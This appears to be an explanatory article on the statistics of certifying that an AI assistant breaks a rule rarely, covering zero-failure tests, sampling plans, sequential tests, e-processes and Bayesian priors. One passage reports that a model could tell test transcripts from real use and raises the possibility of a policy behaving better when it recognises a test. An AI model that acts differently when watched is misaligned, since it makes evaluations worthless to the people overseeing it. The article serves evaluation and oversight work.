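# How many human judgments it takes to certify a low violation rate

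## What is being certified and what counts as a human judgment

Certifying a low violation rate means showing, with a known chance of error, that an AI system breaks a given rule no more often than a stated limit. Suppose a company's support assistant must never tell a customer that a refund has gone through when it has not. The developer wants to claim that the assistant breaks this rule in at most 1 in 10,000 conversations. People must read conversations to check that claim, and the question is how many they have to read.

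In the simplest case, certifying a violation rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 human judgments, with no violations found. This figure comes from the rule of three, a shortcut that divides three by the limit. At two minutes per conversation, these judgments take 1,000 hours for one rule and one version of the assistant. Whether the simplest case applies depends on exactly what the developer is claiming.

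### The terms of the claim

The *policy* is the AI system under test, with fixed instructions, tools and settings. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, includes in the tested configuration the model's weights, the system prompt, retrieval, filters, caching, routing and the settings that control how the model selects words. A change to any of them can invalidate earlier evidence. One such setting is temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled answers to one prompt from one model and saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0.

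A *rollout* is one complete run of the policy on one input. It may be a single reply, a whole support conversation, or an agent's task with hundreds of tool calls. The developer has to fix this unit before counting anything, because the violation rate depends on it. If an assistant breaks a rule in 1 of 100,000 replies and each conversation has ten replies, roughly 1 conversation in 10,000 contains a violation.

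A *violation* is a rollout that breaks the stated rule. Each rollout either is a violation or isn't, so a rule about graded harm needs a cut-off. In Zhao's example, also a billing assistant, only failures of severity 3 or higher on a written scale count. The *violation rate*, p, is the probability that a rollout on an input drawn from a stated distribution is a violation. The *target rate*, ε, is the upper limit on p that the developer wants to claim, here 0.0001.

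A *certificate* is a statement that p is at most ε. The *error probability* α is the highest allowed chance that the procedure certifies a policy whose violation rate exceeds this target, so 95% confidence means α = 0.05. It describes the procedure, not the particular assistant. If the developer ran the procedure on many assistants that all exceeded the target, at most 1 in 20 would pass. The probability that an assistant which passed is within the limit can differ from 95%, and calculating it requires a prior belief about p.

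### Why a rate needs a distribution of inputs

Let D(x) be the probability of input x, and let v(x) be the probability that the policy produces a violation on x. The violation rate p is then the sum of D(x) · v(x) over all inputs, so a change in D can change p even if the policy stays the same.

A model's measured violation rate can depend heavily on which prompts are used. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of misbehavior for several of OpenAI's models, both in real ChatGPT traffic and on a set of prompts that had previously drawn misbehavior from models. For GPT-5.4, harassing content appeared in 63.4 of every 100,000 replies in real traffic and in 21.0% of cases on the difficult prompts, about 330 times as often. Both figures are valid, but each applies only to the kind of prompts it was measured on. The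 real-traffic figure also leaves out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, among others, so it doesn't cover all ChatGPT use.

An average over inputs also does not show how the violations are spread. A rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that one opening message in 10,000 makes the assistant fail every time, or that every opening message makes it fail once in 10,000 attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats the distribution of inputs and the distribution of outputs for a given input as two separate axes of safety. For some of the queries in that study, a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. Nazeri and colleagues work only on the output axis and bound the probability of harm for one fixed prompt. Even a rigorous bound of this kind does not cover other prompts.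 The refund claim is about the average over customers' conversations, so it does not depend on which of the two patterns holds.

An attacker who searches for bad openings and adapts to the defenses does not draw inputs from any fixed distribution, so Zhao separates security claims from claims about ordinary use. A certificate for normal traffic gives no protection against a customer who has learned which message triggers the false refund notice.

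### Finding, estimating and certifying

Finding a violation can take only one human judgment. If a tester suspects that long disputes confuse the assistant, the tester can write fifty of them, and the first false refund notice proves that p is not zero. Zhao calls this debug testing and contrasts it with acceptance testing, which treats the system as if it were already in use. Debug testing deliberately favors hard and suspicious cases, so the number of violations it finds has no fixed relation to p. Zhao illustrates this with Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

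A close estimate of the violation rate p requires a sample that contains some violations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that evaluation on a fixed reference distribution preserves prevalence but loses resolution when events are rare. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the work by Williams and colleagues, says that their method cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million has about a 90% chance of containing no failures.

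Certifying means deciding only whether the evidence supports an upper limit on the violation rate p. A clean sample, meaning a set of rollouts in which the readers found no violation, can support the claim that p is at most 1 in 10,000 without showing whether p is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 20 billion. An estimate below the limit may not be enough for a certificate. In a hypothetical case of Zhao's, the limit is 2.5%, the estimate is 1.8% and the 95% upper bound is 2.9%. The service fails the test, although nobody has shown that its true rate is above the limit. Collecting more known violations does not help either. Nazeri and colleagues add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find, which gives a proven lower bound on the rate. A certificate needs an upper bound, which depends on everything the search did not reach.

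A procedure could avoid certifying bad policies by certifying nothing, so a useful one must also pass good policies most of the time. Dodge and Romig (1941) calculated how to meet both requirements for factory goods in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*. For lots of 1,000 pieces and a limit of 3% defective, an inspector may examine 75 pieces and accept the lot only if none is defective, or examine 170 and accept it with up to two defective. Both plans accept a lot that is exactly at the limit one time in ten. But goods that are only 0.45% defective pass the smaller inspection 71% of the time and the larger one 96% of the time. The larger inspection gives the customer the same protection at the limit, but makes a producer's good lots less likely to be rejected by chance.

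### Rollouts, scores and labels

Testing the refund assistant can involve three separate kinds of work. The developer generates rollouts, a *judge model* (an AI model or classifier that scores rollouts in place of a person) may score them, and people may read some of them. The first two take computing time. A *label* is one human judgment on whether one rollout is a violation, and the question here is how many labels are needed. If two people judge the same rollout, that counts as two labels.

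A method that needs fewer model outputs does not necessarily need fewer human judgments. Angell and colleagues estimate rates of harmful answers with 5% of the samples that plain repeated sampling would take, but they count model outputs, not hours of reading. Williams and colleagues examined about 1.3 million conversations, and GPT-5 supplied every label of misbehavior. They also registered in advance a prediction close to a certificate, that no new type of misaligned behavior would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. The arithmetic is sound for about 700,000 sampled items and an error probability of 5%, but it assumes that the audit notices every new type that appears at least ten times in the sample and that there are at most ten such types. The evidence that the audit can detect new types was a retrospective test, in which it would have caught one fairly common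 behavior.

Nazeri and colleagues let a list of banned words, a trained classifier or human moderators give the verdict on each output. The same mathematics is valid for all three because the proof takes the verdict as the truth. With a classifier, the result is therefore a bound on how often the classifier flags an output, and a developer who wants to make a claim about actual false refund notices has to know how the two are related. Two numbers describe this relation. *Sensitivity* is the share of true violations that a person or judge model recognizes, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless rollouts that a person or judge model calls violations. Somebody has to label rollouts to measure either number for a judge model, so using one moves the human work to this step instead of eliminating it.

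### Where the question comes from

Factories, hospitals and aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. At the Bell System, Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, set out how to accept or reject a batch of goods after inspecting part of it. Their "lot tolerance" corresponds to the target rate and their "consumer's risk" to the error probability. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* notes that the US military used the method for bullets in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship, and stresses that the purpose is to decide about a lot, not to estimate its quality. In medicine, the typical case is a series of operations without a complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, told surgeons who were reporting zero deaths in keyhole surgery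 that zero in n patients is compatible with a risk as high as 3/n. They took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* Software errors can also be treated statistically, even though a program does not wear out and gives the same result for the same input in the same state. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that the inputs come from the program's surroundings and arrive by chance, so the errors do too. They conclude that it is infeasible to quantify software reliability at the level aircraft require.

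### What the simplest answer assumes

The figure of 30,000 labels holds if the rollouts are independent, the labels are correct and the test inputs resemble those in deployment. The policy must also stay the same throughout, and the developer must not tune it on the test sample.

Trials can easily fail to be independent. A hundred conversations about the same billing outage are not a hundred separate trials, and Zhao warns that 2,000 related responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones. The simplest calculation also uses the same probability of failure for every trial. Drawing inputs at random from the deployment distribution meets this condition, because each draw then has probability p of being a violation, however much the inputs differ in difficulty. A hand-built test set doesn't guarantee this. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon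 and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for software that estimates customers' ages, which the software fails if it passes even one minor as an adult. To show how large the test should be, the paper simulates age estimates by adding random errors to made-up ages, with equal numbers for each year from 12 to 17. A 17-year-old is much easier to mistake for an adult than a 12-year-old, and the paper sensibly treats the standard formula as a rule of thumb for the size of the test, without strong claims about reliability.

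Dodge and Romig assume correct labels, stating that in their theory the inspector "never overlooks a defect." That may be a fair approximation for a lamp that either lights or doesn't. But a reader who sees only the refund conversation, without the payment record, cannot tell a false notice from a true one and will label both as harmless. Each missed violation lowers the violation rate measured in the sample.

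Test inputs need to resemble deployment in more than their mix of topics, because some models can tell when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts of its own runs into tests and real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each conventional test suite as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a policy behaves better when it recognizes a test, a clean sample from such a suite is no evidence of how it behaves with customers. Replaying real conversations largely removes the cues, but customers will ask about other things next month, so Zhao ties the example claim to a period of validity and to limits on how much may change before retesting is required.

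## Mathematical results: how many labels a random sample needs

If the assumptions above hold, the number of labels needed depends only on the target rate ε, the error probability α and how many violations the developer will tolerate in the sample.

### The zero-failure test

The simplest plan tolerates none. People label n random rollouts, and the developer certifies the policy only if every label is clean. If the policy breaks the rule with probability p, one rollout is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent rollouts are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises, so among the policies that ought to fail, those just above the target have the best chance of passing. Their chance is about (1 − ε)^n. The certificate is therefore sound if

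(1 − ε)^n ≤ α, which means n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − ε).

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues used this formula to decide how many minors they needed to test an age-checking system. At 95% confidence, the formula gave 58.4, 597.6 and 1,496.3 minors for failure rates of 5%, 0.5% and 0.2%, which they rounded up to 60, 600 and 1,500. For the much lower rates that matter here, the formula gives the following sample sizes.

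| Target rate ε | Clean labels for 95% confidence | Clean labels for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

The rule of three approximates the 95% column. When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is very close to −ε, so n is about ln(1/α)/ε. For α = 0.05 the numerator is 2.996, which rounds to 3. Both approximations slightly overestimate n, so 3/ε clean labels are always enough.

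Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra labels than lowering the target violation rate. Going from 95% to 99% confidence adds 54% to the number of labels, while lowering the target from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 multiplies it by ten. A developer who wants to certify ten rules, with at most a 5% chance that any certificate is wrong, can set α to 0.005 for each rule. Each rule then needs 5.3/ε clean labels instead of 3/ε.

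Solving the same equation for p gives the 95% upper limit after n clean labels, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. If the sample contains k violations, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer violations would occur with probability exactly α. This is the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, limit. It is about 4.74/n after one violation and 6.30/n after two. A developer with 30,000 labels and one violation can claim a rate below about 1 in 6,300, but not below 1 in 10,000.

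Two common ways of computing the upper limit work poorly when a sample contains no violations. Many statistics programs report a two-sided 95% interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end and so gives a limit of 3.69/n. This is safe but requires more labels than necessary. The textbook formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is dangerous because the estimate and the standard error are both zero. The upper limit is then also zero, so even ten labels without a violation would be taken as proof that the assistant never breaks the rule.

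The formula needs a small change if the claim is only about a finite set of past conversations. Suppose a company has logs of 100,000 conversations and wants to show that at most ten contain a false refund notice. Each conversation people read leaves fewer that could contain an undetected violation, and about 23,800 clean labels are enough. The result does not extend to next month's conversations.

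### Why random labels cannot do better

No procedure can give the same guarantee from fewer random labels than the zero-failure test. Any procedure that certifies a policy after n clean labels, whatever it does with other samples, will sometimes certify a policy with a violation rate slightly above the target ε. Such a policy produces n clean labels with probability just under (1 − ε)^n. The probability of this error must be at most α, so (1 − ε)^n cannot exceed α. The zero-failure test requires only this condition, so the 29,956 labels it needs for a target of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence are the minimum.

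A developer could try to use fewer labels by certifying a clean sample only with some probability q. By the same argument, q(1 − ε)^n ≤ α. With 15,000 labels, q can be at most 22%, so an assistant that never breaks the rule would fail certification more than three times in four.

Reading the conversations more closely does not lower the minimum either. Suppose a copy of a flawless assistant adds a false refund notice to slightly more than one in 10,000 conversations, for no visible reason. Its clean conversations are indistinguishable from the flawless assistant's, however carefully people study them. Adjusting the sample size along the way does not help, because a flawless assistant produces only clean labels, which give the developer nothing to adjust to. To get below the minimum, the developer has to use something besides random labels, such as a prior belief about p or a judge model that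 chooses which rollouts people read.

Birbil and Chi (2026), in *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, prove a related theorem about systems in which a model makes a forecast and an optimization program turns it into a decision. One such system decides how much each power station should produce under an emissions cap. They prove that with fewer than ln(1/(2δ))/(2ν) random samples, no method can distinguish a violation rate of zero from a positive rate ν with probability greater than 1 − δ.

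For δ = 0.05 this comes to 1.15/ν, or about 11,500 samples for a rate of 1 in 10,000. The theorem is correct, but 11,500 clean labels are far too few to certify that rate, because a policy at the target would produce them 32% of the time. The bound is this low because two steps in the proof are loose. One replaces 1/(1 − ν) by 2, which is accurate only when ν is near one half. The other uses a probability of 2δ where little more than δ is needed. Without these simplifications, the minimum for the proof's two hypotheses is about 2.94/ν, almost the same as the rule of three.

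Birbil and Chi also point out that a developer who fixes one opening message and asks how often the assistant fails on it needs just as many random trials for the same target, since the theorem holds for any distribution. They avoid sampling only for systems where the forecast, the optimization and the rule are all linear and the uncertainty about the input follows a bell curve. For these systems, one optimization run shows how far the decision lies from the boundary of the forbidden region, and the violation rate follows from that distance. This method can't be used for false refund notices in a language model, because nobody can write down such a boundary for them.

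### The chance that a good policy passes

The zero-failure test also often rejects assistants that comfortably meet the target. An assistant that breaks the rule once in 100,000 conversations averages 0.3 violations in 29,956 conversations. The chance of none is e^(−0.3), or 74%, so it fails about one test in four even though its violation rate is a tenth of the target. An assistant with half the target rate passes 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, an assistant needs a violation rate about 58 times lower than the target.

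The remedy, as in Dodge and Romig's larger inspection, is to label more rollouts and tolerate a few violations. In the terms of NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, a plan is a pair (n, c), and the lot fails if the sample of n contains more than c defectives. The chance of passing is the binomial probability of c or fewer violations,

P(pass) = Σ n!/(d!(n − d)!) · p^d · (1 − p)^(n − d), summed over d from 0 to c.

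NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* calculates how often lots pass when n = 52 and c = 3. Lots that are 1% defective pass 99.8% of the time, lots at 3% pass 93.0% of the time, and lots at 12% still pass 11.5% of the time. Passing this plan would certify, with 95% confidence, only that the defect rate is below about 14%. To design a plan, NIST chooses a good defect rate at which lots should usually pass and a bad one at which they should rarely pass, then solves for the n and c that meet both conditions.

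When violations are rare, the number in the sample follows a Poisson distribution that depends only on the product np, so one table of plans covers all small targets. Each plan below has a 5% chance of passing a policy whose violation rate equals the target.

| Violations tolerated | Labels needed | Labels for a target of 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a policy at ε/10 passes | Chance that a policy at ε/2 passes |
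|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/ε | 30,000 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 4.74/ε | 47,400 | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | 6.30/ε | 63,000 | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 7.75/ε | 77,500 | 99% | 46% |
| 5 | 10.5/ε | 105,100 | over 99% | 57% |
| 10 | 17.0/ε | 169,600 | over 99% | 77% |
| 17 | 25.5/ε | 255,000 | over 99% | 90% |

An assistant can be certified even after 17 false refund notices turn up in a sample of 255,000, because that rate, 1 in 15,000, is far enough below the target that chance is an unlikely explanation.

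The best plan depends on how low the developer expects the assistant's violation rate to be. If the rate is a tenth of the target, a plan that allows one violation gives the assistant at least a 90% chance of passing. For the same chance at a fifth of the target, the plan must allow three violations and use 7.75/ε labels. At a third, it must allow seven violations and use 13.1/ε labels. Close to the target, the number of labels grows with the inverse square of the gap between the rate and the target. An assistant whose rate is 90% of the target would need about 815/ε labels, which is more than eight million for a target of 1 in 10,000. In practice, a developer can afford certification only if the assistant's violation rate is several times lower than the target.

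Ivrissimtzis and colleagues consider it legitimate to tolerate a few failures, but they prefer the zero-failure test for software that estimates ages. They argue that a tolerated failure is ambiguous because it may reflect a deliberate trade between two kinds of error or just an allowance for bad photographs in the test set. Their own simulation shows the danger of allowing no failures. They raised the software's age threshold until it caught every minor in the test, and a single outlier pushed the threshold to 26.9 years with 600 minors, compared with 25.1 years with 1,500. They answer that testing is inexpensive in their setting and easy to repeat. That answer does not apply to refund conversations, where every repetition takes another thousand hours of reading.

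A better reason to be wary of tolerating violations is that when people find a false refund notice, the developer will usually want to fix whatever caused it. The repaired assistant is a new policy, so strictly speaking, its count of clean labels starts again from zero.

### Stopping early

If a developer finds one violation among the first 29,956 conversations, then reads another 17,500 and switches to the plan that tolerates one, the 5% guarantee no longer holds. For a policy at the target, there is a 5.0% chance that the first batch is clean and a 2.6% chance that it contains exactly one violation and the extension contains none. The policy passes in either case, so the error probability is 7.6%. Each further extension raises it again. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance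 test is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if there is nothing to find.

A plan that sets both stages in advance avoids the problem. For a target of 1 in 10,000, the developer can certify the assistant if the first 33,000 labels contain no violations. If they contain exactly one, the developer continues to about 55,300 labels in total, stops if another violation appears, and certifies otherwise. Across both stages, the chance of wrongly certifying an assistant is at most 5%. An assistant whose violation rate is a tenth of the target passes about 91% of the time and needs fewer than 38,000 labels on average. The fixed plan passes the same assistant 92% of the time but needs 47,400 labels.

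*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) extends this idea to a test that can stop after any observation. The *sequential probability ratio test* compares two rates, here a bad rate of ε and a good rate of ε/10. After each label, the developer divides the probability of the labels so far at the good rate by their probability at the bad rate. This ratio starts at 1. A clean label multiplies it by (1 − ε/10)/(1 − ε), which is about 1 + 0.9ε. A violation divides it by ten, since violations are ten times as common at the bad rate.

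The developer certifies the policy when the ratio reaches an upper threshold, rejects it when the ratio falls to a lower one, and otherwise takes another label. Wald's approximate thresholds for error probabilities of 5% in both directions are 19 and 1/19. Using 20 and 1/20 instead guarantees that neither error probability exceeds 5%.

Without violations, the ratio reaches 20 after ln(20)/(0.9ε) labels, or about 3.3/ε. Every violation adds ln(10)/(0.9ε), about 2.6/ε, to the number of labels required. For a target of 1 in 10,000, the rule looks like this:

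| Violations so far | Certify after this many labels in total | Reject if the latest violation came within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,300 | – |
| 1 | 58,900 | – |
| 2 | 84,500 | the first 17,900 labels |
| 3 | 110,000 | the first 43,500 labels |

The test is therefore slow to certify and quick to reject. An assistant that breaks the rule in 1 of 100 conversations will usually fail at its second violation, after about 200 labels. One that breaks it in 1 of 1,000 fails after about 2,000. RAC, the US Defense Department's Reliability Analysis Center, shows the same asymmetry in *Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing*, with devices that should survive a 20-hour test about 90% of the time and are unacceptable at 82%. Its test cannot accept a device type before 20 have survived in a row, but by its formulas three failures in a row are enough to reject. (The text gives four, but the third failure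 already crosses the boundary.)

The sequential test takes about 25,000 labels on average for a policy whose violation rate is exactly at the target, and passes it 4.9% of the time. For a policy with a tenth of that rate, it takes about 42,500 labels and passes it 98% of the time. A fixed plan with about the same chance of passing the better policy allows two violations and takes 63,000 labels, so the sequential test needs about a third fewer. Its advantage on bad policies is smaller than it looks, because readers using a fixed plan can also stop once they have found too many violations, which in the zero-failure test means the first one.

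In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948), Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error probabilities needs fewer observations on average. This result holds only at the two violation rates that the test compares, and a real policy's rate can lie between them. At about 0.4ε, the labels don't clearly favor either rate, so the test takes about 55,000 labels on average, with no fixed maximum. A policy at half the target rate passes about 37% of the time, because the test treats only ε/10 as good.

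The zero-failure test is a special case in which the good rate is zero. A single violation then reduces the ratio to zero, and a clean run reaches 20 after 3.0/ε labels. With a good rate of ε/10, the developer needs about 11% more labels after a clean run but can still pass the test after a violation. The test still assumes independence. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, an industrial standard, makes the same assumption and recommends that inspectors record only whether an item conforms if one defect in it tends to cause others.

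### Evidence that stays valid at any stopping point

Wald's test assumes that the developer follows a stopping rule. In practice, a manager may ask for results early, or the budget may run out and then grow again. An *e-process* is a running score that allows for this. If the hypothesis under test is true, the expected score is at most 1 whenever the developer stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the results so far. Ville's inequality implies that, if the hypothesis is true, the score has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. For 95% confidence, the developer can watch the score continuously and certify the policy whenever the score reaches 20.

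The score is easiest to understand as the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis that p is at least ε. Wald's ratio is one such series of bets. If the true rate is p, the gambler's money after one more rollout is on average multiplied by

p · (1/10) + (1 − p) · (1 − ε/10)/(1 − ε).

This equals 1 when p = ε and is smaller for every larger p, so the bets are never favorable against a policy that should fail, whether its violation rate is at the target or above it. If the gambler still turns one dollar into twenty, either p is below ε or an event with probability at most 5% has occurred.

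A developer who has collected 20,000 clean labels for a target of 1 in 10,000 has a score of about 6. The developer can pause labeling for a month and then continue from 6, if the assistant and its customers have not changed. Under a fixed plan, a developer who stops at 20,000 can claim only a weaker limit, and continuing without having planned to would put the guarantee at risk.

The gambler can also split the dollar between several good rates, since an average of e-processes is an e-process. With half the money on a rate of zero and half on ε/10, the gambler reaches $20 after 3.14/ε labels if there are no violations, compared with 3.33/ε if all the money is on ε/10. If there is one violation, the half on zero is lost, and the developer needs about 6.7/ε labels in total instead of 5.9/ε. Splitting the money this way suits someone who believes the assistant is almost flawless but does not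 want one violation to end the test. Even with no violations, no split can reach $20 in fewer than about 3/ε labels, because the lower bound applies to e-processes too.

The choice of method matters much more for rare violations than the price of stopping freely. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, also certifies that violations are rare enough and also allows stopping at any time. The aim is to bound how often a model answers one particular question wrongly before showing the user an answer. But this method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which makes the same allowance for random variation whether the violation rate is 50% or almost zero. After n clean samples, the upper limit is

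√( ln(2 · log₂(2n)/α) / (2n) ).

The Hoeffding margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, whereas the exact limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For a target of 1 in 10,000, the Hoeffding formula requires more than 350 million clean labels, about 12,000 times as many as the zero-failure test. Mohandas describes Hoeffding bounds as a robust choice when an automatic checker gives noisy verdicts, but neither the inequality nor the exact limit can correct the checker's mistakes. The experiments use a tolerance of 40%, which makes the excess less noticeable, and their reported sample counts do not fit the formula. Questions classed as easy reportedly took 9.3 samples on average to certify, but the formula requires at least 17 even if every answer is correct.

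### Auditing with targeted samples

All of these tests let the developer choose when to stop, but the conversations must still be drawn at random from the deployment distribution. Testers often choose their next cases based on earlier failures instead. Like any debug testing, such a search cannot certify the violation rate p. Zhou and colleagues use it to test whether the system has a failure mode, which they define as a sufficiently large group of inputs on which accuracy falls below a threshold q. In their experiments, "sufficiently large" means at least 5% of all inputs.

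They run two tests side by side. The first tests the hypothesis that no failure mode exists, which they reject if the system gives enough wrong answers in the suspected groups. The second tests the hypothesis that the auditor, meaning the person or program choosing the cases, will find a failure mode within m cases and keep sampling from it. If the system keeps performing well on the auditor's groups after those m cases, they reject this hypothesis and the system passes the audit. Each test has its own e-process, and the audit ends when either e-process reaches 1/α.

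Zhou and colleagues prove three results about this procedure:

- If the auditor's method is certain to find a failure mode eventually whenever there is one, then as the budget grows without limit, passing the audit becomes equivalent to having no failure mode.
- No valid test can pass a system before m cases with a probability greater than α. An auditor who has found nothing so far may still find something on the next case, so early success proves nothing about the rest of the search.
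- The chance of a wrong verdict is at most α for the two tests together, without any correction for running both, since the two starting hypotheses cannot both be true.

The main experiment simulated whether a model answered each of 448 graduate-level science questions correctly. In the version with the worst failure mode, accuracy on chemistry questions was between 25% and 40%, against a threshold of 85%. A program that learned from each answer which questions to try next detected failure modes more often than auditing plans fixed beforehand. An auditor that already knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 questions. The fixed plans often passed flawed models. Those verdicts were correct only in that the models had survived those particular audits, so a pass from a weak auditor is little evidence that a model is sound.

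In the other experiment, which used real data, a language model had extracted information on 28 topics, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall but only 58% on the worst topic, and 11 topics fell below the threshold of 83%. The learning program had no list of topics, but it still concentrated on the ones where the model was less accurate. The correlation between a topic's accuracy and how often the program chose it was −0.84.

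Such small samples are enough because the failures are common. At a threshold of 85%, a group of inputs may fail up to 15% of the time and still count as acceptable, which is 1,500 times the rate in the refund claim. At lower rates, targeted search would still help show that an assistant is bad, since a few violations are strong evidence against a very strict limit. But passing an audit would take as many correct answers as passing the zero-failure test. In the test that passes a system, each correct answer can multiply the score by at most 1/q, where q is the threshold. Reaching a score of 20 therefore takes at least 19 correct answers at q = 0.85 and at least 29,956 at q = 0.9999, all collected after the search budget is spent.

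## Mathematical results: what prior evidence and task structure add

To certify the refund assistant with fewer than 29,956 clean labels, a developer needs information that the labels don't provide. This can be a reason to believe, before any testing, that the assistant is good, or knowledge of the steps that every violation must go through.

### How much depends on the prior

Bayesian statistics lets an assessor count earlier beliefs as evidence. The assessor writes down a *prior*, a probability distribution for the violation rate p before testing. Each clean label multiplies the weight on every possible rate p by 1 − p, so high rates lose weight faster than low ones. Dividing by the total weight gives the *posterior*, which the assessor uses to find the probability that p is at most ε.

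People with no particular view often choose the uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean labels, the posterior probability that p is at most ε is 1 − (1 − ε)^(n+1). This is the zero-failure formula with one extra label, so a target of 1 in 10,000 at 95% takes 29,955 clean labels instead of 29,956. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) found the same difference of one when they compared the two methods in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The uniform prior makes so little difference because it assigns a probability of only 1 in 10,000 to the assistant's rate being below 1 in 10,000.

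If the assessor instead gives a probability of 1/2 to p = 0 and wants to be 95% sure that p is at most ε = 1 in 10,000, the number of labels needed depends on how the other half of the probability is spread. If it is uniform over 0 to 1, 18 clean labels are enough. An assistant drawn from that half produces n clean labels with an average probability of 1/(n + 1), so after 18 of them a flawless assistant is 19 times as probable as a flawed one. If the other half is uniform between 0 and 1 in 100, the assessor needs about 1,600 clean labels. If all of it is just above the target, the assessor needs about 29,400, because (1 − ε)^n has to fall to 1/19.

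All three assessors assign the same probability to the assistant being flawless. They disagree only about how bad a flawed assistant would be, which few people could estimate precisely.

Their 95% also differs from the 95% of a certificate because it is a posterior probability, which is convincing only to someone who shares the prior. An assistant that breaks the rule slightly more than once in 10,000 conversations produces 18 clean labels 99.8% of the time, so the first assessor would pass nearly every such assistant.

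### Stating only the beliefs an assessor can defend

*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in a million, rather than a complete prior. The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favorable answer.

Zhao and colleagues prove what this worst prior looks like when the assessor has confidence θ that p is at most g, a goal stricter than the target ε. If all labels are clean, the worst prior has only two points, with probability θ at g and the remaining 1 − θ just above ε. Among the rates that meet the goal, g is the one that clean labels favor least. Among the rates that miss the target, the one just above ε is the hardest to rule out. The prior puts nothing between g and ε, since belief there would help the claim. After n clean labels, the probability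 that p is at most ε is therefore at least

θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)^n].

Setting this to 95% gives n ≈ [ln 19 + ln((1 − θ)/θ)] / (ε − g). For a target of 1 in 10,000 and a goal of 1 in a million, this gives the following numbers.

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Clean labels needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,900 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 80% | 15,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |

The paper's example of fatal accidents with self-driving cars has the same proportions. It requires 69 million miles without a fatality at 90% prior confidence and 476 million at 10%, compared with 275 million for the zero-failure test. An assessor with 10% confidence needs more labels than the zero-failure test because the worst prior makes a bad assistant nine times as likely as a good one. An assessor with 90% confidence needs only a quarter as many labels as the zero-failure test. But an assistant whose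 violation rate equals the target passes a 7,500-label test 47% of the time, so much of the assurance comes from the prior belief.

Clean labels also can't support a limit below g, however many the assessor collects, because the assessor has stated no beliefs about lower rates. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, found a similar floor for the probability that a system fails on its next use. An expert who is 99% sure that this probability is below 0.0005 can claim only 0.0105 before testing, because the remaining 1% might mean a system that always fails. After 50 clean tests, the expert can claim 0.000573. More tests bring the figure closer to 0.0005 but never below it, unless the expert also gives some probability to the system never failing.

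This method needs many more labels if a violation occurs during the test. The worst prior then places the good assistant at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, where a violation is least likely. If that rate is 1 in 100 million, the assessor with 90% confidence needs about 99,600 labels after one violation. The fixed plan that tolerates one violation takes 47,400 and uses no prior belief. If the assessor considers p = 0 possible and states no further beliefs, no number of labels is enough. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that the assessor can avoid this result only with evidence that the system is very good but not perfect.

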